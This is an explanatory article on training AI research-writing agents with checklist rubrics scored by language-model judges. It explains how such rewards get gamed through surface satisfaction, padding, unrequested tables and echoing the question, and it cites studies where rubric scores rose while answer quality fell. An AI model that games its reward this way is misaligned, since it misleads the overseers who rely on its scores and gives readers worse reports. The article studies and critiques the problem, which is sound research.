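# Checklist rubrics as rewards for AI research-writing agents, and how they are gamed

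## Research-writing agents and rewards computed from a checklist

A research-writing agent is a language model that takes a question, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one under the name "deep research", and technical papers usually call them deep research agents. Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model writes several reports on the same question, a procedure scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write reports like those that scored well. For long reports, the score often comes from a second language model that checks the report against each item on a checklist. A model trained this way can learn to satisfy the checklist without writing a better report.

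Developers use a checklist because a research report usually has no answer key. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one, and in coding it can run the tests. A few research questions also have one right answer. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which material has a certain band gap and a certain density of crystal defects, where the answer is gallium nitride. But people mostly ask these agents questions with no single right answer, such as whether social media has done society more good than harm. Two good reports on that question could reach opposite verdicts and share almost no sources. They could also differ greatly in length. On the same prompts, the average report length of the three commercial agents tested in *ResearchRubrics* ranged from about 1,800 to 7,500 words.

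The *policy* is the model being trained. The checklist is a *rubric*, a list of written *criteria*, usually specific to one question, each with a *weight* for its importance. The *judge*, normally another language model, decides whether the report meets each criterion. *RubricHub* (2026) separates requirements that a program can check without a judge, such as a word count, from qualities that a model has to assess by reading, such as depth of reasoning. Most of what matters in a research report falls into the second group.

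### What a rubric looks like

ResearchRubrics is a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, with 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, between 20 and 43 per prompt, all written by people. One expert drafted a prompt and its criteria, a second returned them for revision until satisfied, and a third made the final changes. The paper illustrates this process with the social media question. An early criterion checks whether the answer talked about "different stuff like politics". The next draft has "a few key areas", and the final one requires at least five named domains. Each revision makes the criterion easier to mark consistently, but also turns a loose idea of breadth into a number that a writer can aim at.

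Three of the final criteria for that prompt, shortened, are these:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Identifies at least five domains of society, such as mental health, politics or the economy | +5 |
| Covers policy or regulatory responses to social media in at least one domain | +3 |
| Makes blanket statements, especially about mental health, without citations | −4 |

Weights run from −5 to +5, and items weighted +4 or higher, or −4 or lower, count as mandatory. A negative weight marks a fault, and a report loses points if the judge finds it. The first two items are *presence criteria*, which a report meets by containing something. The last works as an *absence criterion*, because a report avoids the penalty by not having the fault.

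The usual way to turn verdicts into one number is the *additive reward*. Multiply each weight by its verdict, add up the results, and divide by the total positive weight:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the judge finds it satisfied and 0 if not. Sharma and colleagues also tried a middle verdict worth 0.5. Their sample report covers five domains, leaves out regulation, and gets a partial verdict on the criterion that penalizes blanket statements. On these three criteria alone, it earns 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 points out of a possible 8, or 0.375. Under yes-or-no marking, they count a partial verdict as a no, so the same report earns 5 out of 8, or 0.625. They describe yes-or-no marking as the strict version. It is stricter about what a report should contain but more lenient about faults, because a partial fault loses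 no points.

A score can fall below zero. EvalScope, software that runs the benchmark, leaves negative totals as they are, according to its *ResearchRubrics* documentation page. The page's sample task is an itinerary for Independence Day 2025 in Washington. A plan earns 5 points for covering the day from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. and loses 4 for including events from other years.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles faults differently, by rewording each one as a positive criterion ("The response avoids misinformation") and awarding points when a response meets it. This keeps the score between 0 and 1, but an answer that says almost nothing also gets those points because it avoids misinformation. Such criteria make up only about 13% of the items in the paper's medical rubrics.

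Careful rubrics take people a long time to write. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or roughly 28 hours per prompt, and training needs thousands of prompts. ResearchQA, a larger benchmark that *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, has 21,400 questions, each with about seven or eight criteria that draw partly on published survey articles. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics for their roughly 40,000 training prompts.

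### Where the idea came from

Before checklists, the standard substitute for an answer key was a learned reward model. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward. Gunjal and colleagues object that such models tend to rely on surface features like length and formatting, and that they need many comparisons. A cheaper alternative is to ask a language model for a mark out of ten, but this leaves the criteria up to the model each time it marks an answer.

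Two papers of 2025 put a checklist in place of both. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, worked on ordinary instruction following, with no searching and no reports. They had a model write yes-or-no questions for 130,000 user instructions. A judge with 72 billion parameters then scored pairs of answers on each question from 0 to 100, with help from small programs where a program could settle the matter. The weighted average decided which answer of a pair was the better one, and a model with 7 billion parameters learned from those pairs. (The method was direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers.)

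Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using the rubric scores of its newly generated answers directly as the reward. Developers have since applied this approach to agents that search and write, such as DR Tulu.

Both papers give much the same two reasons for using checklists. First, people can interpret the reward, because the list shows which items a low-scoring answer failed. Second, a judge's biases affect its scoring less when it answers a narrow, concrete question than when it gives an overall impression.

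Viswanathan and colleagues give an example in which the instruction was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. One answer was a correct translation and the other was a jumble of fragments in several languages. A judge without a checklist gave both answers 100. With the checklist, the same judge gave the translation about 95 and the jumble 0. But the checking program passed both answers, so a check can be concrete and still fail to catch a bad answer.

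Their results are more mixed than the title suggests. Checklist training was the only method they tried that improved the model on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, for example, it raised the share of instructions that the model followed fully from 71.4% to 75.3%, while training on a leading reward model lowered it to 69.5%. But training on the same reward model produced a much higher score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness (44.8 against 36.2), and the reward model was also better at predicting which of two answers people prefer. In their first experiments, the checklist-trained model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer, which they suspected was gaming. They added a criterion to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material.

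Gunjal and colleagues report that their best variant beat a plain mark out of ten by up to 31%, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. I would put more weight on the GPQA-Diamond result because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing, and the test also used a rubric, so a policy that had learned what this judge scores highly would do well in both.

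In the winning variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single overall mark, rather than using the additive reward. The paper reports that fixed weighted sums were easier to interpret but potentially brittle. It is therefore decent evidence that rubrics help a judge, but weaker evidence for adding up the points.

These results are also difficult to apply to research reports because a medical rubric can contain the correct answer. One example in *Rubrics as Rewards* asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The most heavily weighted criteria require a particular formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents over four hours, both taken from a reference answer. Nobody has a reference answer for the social media question.

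The evidence that concrete criteria help in grading reports comes from ResearchRubrics. Sharma and colleagues compared the verdicts of model judges with those of nine human annotators using macro F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and counts each type of verdict equally. With yes-or-no marking, agreement was between 0.72 and 0.76. Short examples in the criteria seem to help the judge. On reports from Google's agent, agreement was 0.733 without them and 0.760 with them. When a language model rewrote the criteria at greater length, agreement on the same reports fell to 0.564.

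Longer reports from the Google and OpenAI agents scored somewhat higher, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.28 between length and score. Sharma and colleagues think this is mostly because longer reports cover more of the criteria. They concede that bias toward length in the judge could produce the same pattern, and that distinguishing the two explanations would take an experiment that varies length while holding content fixed.

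### How training uses the score

Most of the work on rubric rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, devised for training on mathematics problems. A raw score of 0.6 means little by itself, since it could be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. The previous standard method trained a second large network to estimate what score to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with its siblings. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments), the judge scores them all, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

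$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. To limit how much the model changes, training also caps the effect of any single update and penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

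*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others for the same prompt. A rubric criterion that every report in the group meets adds the same amount to every score and cancels out, so the policy learns only from criteria on which its own attempts differ. Because the advantage is divided by the spread of the scores, small differences can count as much as large ones. A group scoring 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 produces the same advantages as one scoring 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. In the basic version of GRPO, every word of a report also gets the same advantage, so if a report scores higher because of its table, training reinforces both the table and the padding around it.

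### What reward hacking means

The rubric score is a *proxy reward*. Training optimises the score, but people want the quality it is supposed to measure. *Reward hacking*, or gaming, happens when the score rises without a matching improvement in that quality. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as an agent finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, often by optimising the objective exactly as its designers wrote it. The model need not intend to game the rubric, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

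The formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Take a proxy reward, a true reward, and the set of policies under consideration. The two rewards are *hackable* if that set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

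where $J$ is the total reward that a policy can expect. In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the thing that matters.

The paper's first example is an additive reward. A robot earns points for each room it cleans in a house. Suppose cleaning the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but the owner simplifies this to one point per room. The robot now earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom (two points) than for cleaning the kitchen (one point), although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms together only 2.5. If the kitchen were worth 2, the same simplification would do no harm. Whether a crude scoring scheme is safe depends on whether several small items can together outscore a large one that is really worth more than all of them combined.

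The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the safe case as one where no change of policy that raises one reward lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues show that if a policy can randomise freely among its actions, this is impossible except in trivial cases, such as a reward that never varies or two rewards that rank every policy identically. By that standard almost any practical rubric is hackable, although training may or may not lead to a policy change that raises the rubric score and lowers the true reward.

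The formal definition is also too narrow for rubrics in one respect. If a policy learns to add a pointless table that raises its score without making the report worse, the definition doesn't count this as hacking. Common usage is looser and includes any case where the policy raises the proxy score without improving quality.

### An example: data centres in 2030

Suppose two reports respond to the question of how much electricity data centres will use in 2030, and the rubric has five criteria worth ten points in all.

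| Criterion | Points | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comparison table | 2 | yes | no |
| Five or more sources | 2 | yes | no (two sources) |
| A quantified range | 2 | yes | yes |
| The main drivers named | 1 | yes | yes |
| An explanation of why forecasts differ | 3 | no | yes |
| **Score** | **10** | **0.7** | **0.6** |

Someone who has to plan around these forecasts would probably prefer B, because it explains why they disagree. Without that explanation, a reader has no way to choose between them. The rubric's writer seems to have agreed, since the explanation carries more points than any other item. B still loses because the table and the sources are worth four points together. With everything else unchanged, the explanation would have to be worth more than four points for B to score higher.

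If both reports are in a GRPO group of four with scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.07. A then gets an advantage of about +1.4, B gets 0, and the weakest report gets about −1.4. (With the sample standard deviation, which some software uses, A gets about +1.2.) Training pushes the policy towards reports like A. It does not penalize B, but it does not reinforce B's explanation either.

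Nothing has been gamed so far, and A's table may be a good one. But after many updates that favor tables and long source lists, a policy can start to produce them even when they add nothing. The table might repeat figures from the paragraph above it, the five sources might all repeat one press release, and the range might be so wide that no outcome could fall outside it. The rubric has no item against any of this, so the fault is an omission in the rubric. If the judge awarded the three points for a sentence that merely remarks that forecasts differ, the fault would be the judge's, and a longer rubric might not fix it. Even with a complete rubric and a judge that never errs, A would still beat B on these weights because of the way the points add up.

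## How report-writing models are trained on rubrics

DR Tulu-8B is a research-writing agent with 8 billion parameters, trained with rubrics. The University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and several other institutions first released it in November 2025. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) explain how they trained it and publish the data, code and model, so readers can follow the whole process. The agent can search Google, read web pages and search scientific papers.

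### Imitation before reinforcement

DR Tulu began as Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose open model that averaged only 31.9 out of 100 on the four benchmarks, even with the team's search tools. GRPO teaches a model little when all of its attempts are bad, so Shao and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. They collected about 16,000 examples, of which about 10,000 end in a long report and the rest in a short answer. GPT-5 wrote most of them, and each one records the reasoning, the searches and the final answer. The team discarded examples that broke the required format or gave a wrong answer to a question with a known answer.

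Fine-tuning alone raised DR Tulu's average score to 53.9, a bigger gain than the later reinforcement learning added. Much of its ability therefore comes from imitating a stronger model rather than from rubrics.

### Criteria written from search results

The reinforcement learning used about 9,000 questions that call for a long answer. Around 4,000 came from Gunjal and colleagues' training data and already had rubrics. The rest were questions people had asked search assistants and scientific question-answering tools. For these, the team ran a search on each question before training, gave the top ten results to a language model, and asked it to list at least five elements a good answer must contain, each with supporting passages. These criteria stay in the rubric throughout training.

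The search matters because models tend to write vague criteria from memory. A model can write "The response should discuss benchmarks" without knowing the subject, and a report can satisfy that criterion with a passing mention or an invented fact. A criterion that names the benchmarks is harder to satisfy this way. The team counted 22% of the criteria written from memory as specific in this sense, against 56% of those written from search results.

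### Criteria written during training

A rubric written in advance can't cover everything a policy will try, so DR Tulu's rubrics change as it trains. At each step, the policy writes eight reports on a question. GPT-4.1 then reads the reports, the searches behind them and the existing rubric, and writes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria describe strengths the rubric doesn't yet reward, such as a relevant finding that only one of the searches turned up. Negative criteria penalize faults, and GPT-4.1 is instructed to reserve them for active mistakes rather than missing features. They can also target reward hacking, such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve the citation score.

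A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The weighted scores form the main part of the reward, alongside separate rewards for format, searching and citations. New criteria apply immediately to the eight reports that prompted them.

In the last step, the software prunes the criteria added during training. It deletes any criterion on which all eight reports scored the same and keeps at most five of the others, choosing those whose scores have the largest standard deviation. A criterion that every report meets cancels out in GRPO, so deleting it doesn't change the training update at that step and saves calls to the judge.

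Shao and colleagues illustrate the negative criteria with a small experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model answers from documents it looks up. The starting rubric had one item, which required the response to mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some responses contained irrelevant Python code, which Qwen models are known to produce but few people would think to penalize in a rubric. In the run with evolving rubrics, GPT-4.1 detected the code and wrote criteria against it, and responses with code became rarer than in the run with the fixed rubric. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it does, because it used only one request and a deliberately thin starting rubric.

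The mechanism also depends on differences between reports. If three of the eight reports contain a pointless table like the one in the data-centre example, GPT-4.1 can compare them with the other five and may write a criterion against it. If all eight contain one, GPT-4.1 is supposed to ignore it, because its prompt excludes anything that applies equally to every response. Even if GPT-4.1 wrote the criterion, it would give GRPO no training signal, and pruning would delete it. A negative criterion therefore has to be introduced before the flaw appears in every report. Pruning can also delete a criterion that works. Once a criterion has removed the code from all eight reports, it no longer separates them, so it is pruned and the code could come back.

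### What the training achieved

The final run took 4,000 steps and 70 days, mostly on 16 GPUs. The reported average over the four benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6, but the four scores that the paper lists for the fine-tuned model average 54.5, which makes the gain about 11 points. The largest rise, from 72.3 to 88.3, was on ScholarQA-CS2, which tests summaries of scientific literature. The HealthBench score rose from 38.1 to 52.8 and the ResearchQA score from 68.5 to 75.7. The score on DeepResearchBench, a set of 100 general research questions in English and Chinese, rose from 39.0 to 45.4.

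OpenAI's deep research agent averaged 64.9 on the same four benchmarks. It cost about $1.80 per question, compared with $0.002 for DR Tulu. DR Tulu beat it only on ScholarQA-CS2, where citations account for half of the score, and trailed it slightly on the other three.

To test how much the type of rubric matters, the team trained an earlier fine-tuned model for 500 steps with each of three types of fixed rubric, using only scientific questions. The general rubric was the same short list for every question, covering comprehensiveness, thoroughness, factual accuracy and coherence. A model wrote the closed-book rubrics from memory, tailoring them to each question. The search-based rubrics were DR Tulu's initial ones.

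| Rubric used in training | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Search-based rubrics produced the highest average scores, but almost all of the improvement was on ScholarQA-CS2. Some of that improvement probably came from rewarding citations directly during training, rather than from the rubrics. On the other three benchmarks, the general and closed-book rubrics made the model worse. The search-based rubrics mostly avoided this, although ResearchQA still fell by 1.7 points. With longer training, the main run's HealthBench score rose from 42.2 after 1,000 steps to 52.8 by the end.

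Evolving the rubrics, the most elaborate part of the method, brought a modest gain of up to 2 points over the search-based rubrics alone, averaged over three of the benchmarks. The gap widened during training. Both versions beat a run with random rewards, an important control because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve even when the reward is meaningless.

The team also tried Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, as both the judge and the writer of new criteria. After 1,000 steps the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. Shao and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't rely on a stronger judge. The individual scores are weaker evidence for this than the average, because with Qwen3-8B ScholarQA-CS2 rose by 13 points, but HealthBench rose by only 1.6, ResearchQA by 0.7 and DeepResearchBench by 0.1.

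### When a higher reward went with worse reports

Shao and colleagues also ran the reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning it first. That model made many more tool calls and earned a higher training reward than the fine-tuned one, but did far worse on the benchmarks.

They conjecture several explanations. The benchmark rubrics may test things that the training rubrics leave out, since physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics and a language model wrote most of the others. The policy may have learned to produce what GPT-4.1-mini in particular scores highly, while the benchmarks use other judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. And when all eight reports in a group are poor, the judge may separate them by superficial features, which training then reinforces.

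With evolving rubrics, each run develops criteria from its own reports, so the rewards of two runs partly measure different things. Within a single run, higher rewards usually went with better benchmark scores. The reward is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a run is still improving, but a poor basis for choosing between two training methods.

### Deriving the question from the criteria

DR Tulu's developers start with a question and then work out what a good answer should contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. Zhu, Wei and colleagues argue that a rubric inferred from a question will miss things, because the question rarely reveals everything a good report should cover.

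A language model takes a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, turns it into a broad question and breaks that into narrower ones, down to three levels. A narrower question stays in this *evidence tree* only if the model can find documents that help to answer it. The average tree has about 55 questions. The model then turns some of the most specific questions into criteria and combines them into a single research question that asks for exactly what the criteria require. GPT-5.1 checked the results, revising 91.5% and dropping 7.9%, which left 9,064 questions with about seven criteria each. Roughly 58% of the criteria require particular facts, and the rest concern reasoning or comparison.

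These rubrics stay fixed during training. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on only 200 examples, then ran 140 steps of reinforcement learning, which took 750 GPU-hours. The resulting DeepRubric model averaged 68.3 on ScholarQA-CS2, ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench. An intermediate version of DR Tulu averaged 68.2 after 1,900 steps and about 9,700 GPU-hours, and the finished version averaged 69.8. The DeepRubric model reached 69.4 when trained on twice as many questions for twice as many steps.

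Their comparison of rubric types partly contradicts DR Tulu's. They used the same training questions and changed only the rubrics. After 75 steps, the evidence-tree rubrics gave an average of 67.1, the closed-book rubrics 64.8, and the search-based rubrics 63.3. Searching before writing a rubric therefore doesn't reliably help. But the test favors the evidence-tree rubrics because the questions came from the same trees, so it doesn't show that trees would help with questions from real users.

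Zhu and colleagues also tested the rubrics without training a model. They took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each, such as names or dates, with plausible wrong ones. With the evidence-tree rubrics, the judge scored the original above the corrupted copy 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% with search-based rubrics. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that evidence-tree rubrics are better at catching factual errors. The test doesn't measure whether they reward insight or penalize padding.

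### Learning to write rubrics from human preferences

The criteria a language model writes may differ from what readers care about, even when they are well grounded in documents. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write rubrics that match human preferences. Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of reports on the same question. At least three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs, and the majority decided which report was better.

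The rubric-writing model was then trained with GRPO. It wrote several rubrics for a question, and a judge used each one to score both reports. A rubric received +1 if it gave the experts' preferred report the higher score and −1 if it didn't. The reward also included a language model's rating of the rubric's quality and a penalty for invalid formatting.

The best model's rubrics matched the experts' choice on 65.7% of pairs held out from training, compared with 60.8% for rubrics that GPT-5 wrote when simply asked to. A general rubric written by people matched it on 48.8%, no better than chance. The team made the pairs hard by keeping only the two best reports on each question. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit. The real limit is probably higher, because a majority vote is less noisy than one expert's choice.

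A few points of accuracy seem to have made a large difference in training. Lv and colleagues used several kinds of rubric to train Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent with 30 billion parameters. It scored 41.8 on DeepResearchBench without any rubric training, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics, and 49.3 with the learned rubrics. However, language models judged the trained agents, so it remains unclear whether the experts would have preferred the new reports.

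### Giving credit to individual steps

The methods so far change the criteria but apply them only to the finished report. An agent may search ten times before it writes, and basic GRPO gives every part of an attempt the same advantage. It therefore reinforces a useless search if the report turns out well, and discourages a good one if the agent later misuses what it found.

Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, divide the work into four stages: planning, research, review of the evidence, and the answer. A judge compares several attempts at the same question and writes separate criteria for each stage. It then gives each stage a score $R_k$, and the stage also receives a share of the scores that come after it:

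$$G_k = R_k + \sum_{j>k} \lambda_{k,j} R_j$$

The weights $\lambda_{k,j}$ set how much credit stage $k$ gets for a later stage $j$, so a plan can earn credit for the research it made possible. GRPO compares the weighted totals stage by stage, so training can reinforce a good plan and discourage a bad answer from the same attempt. The same model also learns to write notes on its finished attempts. A judge rates how useful the notes would be next time, and the best ones go into a bank that later attempts can use.

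Averaged over HealthBench, ResearchQA, DeepResearchBench and ResearchRubrics, RubricEM's 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.2 after fine-tuning to 55.5 after reinforcement learning. The 1,900-step version of DR Tulu averaged 53.6. This comparison overstates the benefit of the new training method, because RubricEM's fine-tuned model already led DR Tulu's by 3.2 points, and that lead shrank to 1.9 after reinforcement learning. In a more informative comparison, Li and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned model for 600 steps under different methods, including DR Tulu's. Stagewise scoring and note-writing each improved on DR Tulu's method, and the two together did best. To save money, they tested each version on only 100 questions per benchmark.

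*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual searches and page visits. Whenever the agent opens a page, a judge checks whether it adds anything towards each criterion beyond what the agent has already found. Suppose one criterion asks why forecasts of data-centre electricity use differ. A page that sets out one agency's assumptions might earn 0.5, a second page repeating them would earn nothing, and a third that adds a useful detail might earn 0.2. The search that led to a page gets some of that page's credit. A search can also earn a little for useful text in results that the agent never opens.

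The method then compares the credit for each step with the average across all the attempts at that question, and adds the result to the ordinary advantage:

$$\tilde{A}_{t} = A^{\text{report}} + A^{\text{step}}_{t}$$

Writing the report itself receives only $A^{\text{report}}$. Starting from Qwen3-8B and using DeepRubric's questions, Zhu, Wang and colleagues compared this method with plain GRPO under the same conditions. The average over four benchmarks was 61.7 with step credit and 58.2 without. When they judged each page in isolation, without tracking what the agent had already found, the average over three of the benchmarks dropped by 3.0 points, which was most of the gain. Despite the extra judging, total training time fell by about 15% because the agent learned to finish its research in fewer steps.

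They also retested the two earlier agents with their own search tools. DR Tulu averaged 55.5 across four tests and DeepRubric averaged 55.2, which broadly supports the claim that DeepRubric's cheaper training produces a comparable model. However, one of the tests uses DeepRubric's kind of question, and DR Tulu was about a point ahead on the other three.

### How far the benchmarks can confirm the gains

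Most of these gains are measured with rubrics. HealthBench, ResearchQA, ResearchRubrics and part of ScholarQA-CS2 use a rubric and a language-model judge. On DeepResearchBench, a language model rates comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well the report follows instructions. The benchmarks' rubrics and judges usually differ from those used in training, which offers some protection. But the doubt about Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench result applies here too, because a policy that has learned what judges tend to credit will score higher on all these tests, even if its reports are no more useful.

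Tests with known answers avoid this problem. A language model still marks many of the responses, but it compares them with a correct answer. DR Tulu's reinforcement learning used only long reports, yet its average score on three sets of short factual questions rose from 58.0 to 61.3. RubricEM's average on four such sets rose from 67.8 to 73.5, mostly because of a 16-point gain on DeepSearchQA, one of the harder ones. These results are good evidence that training on rubrics improved the agents' ability to find information, but they don't show that the reports got better.

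### Plans that experts preferred

Evidence from human readers comes from a related task, writing research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a language model extracts the research goal from each of a set of published papers, along with a rubric for judging plans to reach it. The model being trained, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then writes plans for these goals, and a frozen copy of it from before the training grades them. The model can learn from a copy of itself because only the grader has the rubric.

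In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, machine-learning experts spent 225 hours evaluating the results. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the research goals, and to a plan from Grok-4-Thinking, a commercial model, for 59.6%. They also approved 84% of the rubrics. These comparisons are more direct evidence than any of the benchmark scores that training on rubrics can produce work people prefer. However, the experts judged research plans rather than cited reports, and they might have liked some plans that would fail if carried out.

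Self-grading also limits how far such training can go. The rubric gives the frozen grader a list of what to look for, but the grader is no more skilled than the policy was at the start of training. If it cannot tell a sound justification from a merely plausible one, both earn the same reward. The grader also stays the same while the policy improves, so its blind spots become easier to exploit. The study's prompts instruct the model not to praise its own plan, which blocks at least one easy way to game the grader.

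*PaperGym*, another system that trains models to write research plans, separates the questions from the rubrics because a model can earn reward by paraphrasing when both come from the same content. For example, if the stated goal mentions a confounding factor and the rubric checks whether the plan deals with it, a plan may get the point by restating the problem. DeepRubric deliberately derives its questions and rubrics from the same evidence tree, so that the reward covers exactly what the question asks for. This makes the reward fairer to the policy, but the question also reveals much of the rubric. The agent still has to find information to meet the factual criteria. The criteria about reasoning and comparison have no source documents attached, and a report could more easily satisfy those by echoing the question.

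## When a report contains what was asked for but is no better

A report that echoes its question can earn points without telling the reader anything new. This is an example of *surface satisfaction*, where a report meets a criterion as written but doesn't serve the criterion's purpose. In a post on reward tampering, Anthropic describes the general problem as a model satisfying the letter of its training but not necessarily the spirit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Many rubrics contain a generic item such as "well-organized". A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary meets that item on every question, whatever the summary contains, so training reinforces the habit on all of them.

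Surface satisfaction can look much like other faults in a finished report. In the data-centre example, one criterion awards two points for a comparison table. If the judge awards those points to a report with no table, the judge has made a mistake. If the table compares the right forecasts but the agent misread one figure, that is an honest error, and correcting it would make the table useful without changing the score. If the user asked for a table, supplying one is instruction-following, even if the user never looks at it. In surface satisfaction, the table's figures are correct but nobody asked for it, and deleting it would lower the score by two points without making the report less useful to the reader.

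One pointless table is only weak writing. It becomes gaming when training makes such tables a habit.

### Hard cases

Suppose the table correctly lists how many data centres each continent had in 2020. It is a comparison table, so it meets the criterion, but it doesn't help anyone compare forecasts for 2030. If the criterion had required "a table comparing at least three forecasts for 2030", the same table would fail, and a judge that passed it would be wrong. So whether the rubric or the judge is at fault depends on how precisely the criterion is worded. More precise wording lets a careful judge catch more bad tables, but not all of them, because a table could compare three forecasts that all copy one source and still pass.

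Disclaimers are harder to classify because their value depends on the reader. Medical rubrics often reward advice to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action. That advice may matter to someone thinking of stopping a medicine, but it is useless to a student who wants to know why blood plasma increases during pregnancy.

A long report may be what its reader wanted. Someone preparing a literature review may want every relevant study, and a report three times as long serves that person well if it covers three times as many studies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in four domains, makes this point about ResearchQA, where breadth is the goal. Length is suspicious when a model pads its answers with filler to meet criteria about completeness, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes. Neither length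 nor the rubric score distinguishes useful coverage from padding. To tell them apart, a person or another model has to judge the whole answer without working through the rubric.

### Judging the same answers with and without the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for medical questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 questions with rubrics from RubricHub. The model had no search tools and could write at most 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 words), so its outputs were long answers rather than research reports.

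Part of the paper concerns the exploitation rate, which is how often the training judge credits something that better judges reject. To study the rubric's own faults with as few of these mistakes as possible, the team chose a strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. It agreed with the majority of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on about 92% of medical criteria. The same three models then compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once as a *rubric-free judgement*, in which they saw only the question and the two answers.

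The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison was a tie, they chose the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it. The reverse happened on only 8. Without the rubric, each of the three judges also individually preferred the untrained model, on between 68% and 73% of prompts.

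The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the change when the team repeated the comparison on questions from HealthBench.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
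| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Training made the answers more complete but worse in every other respect. Their average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and they contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

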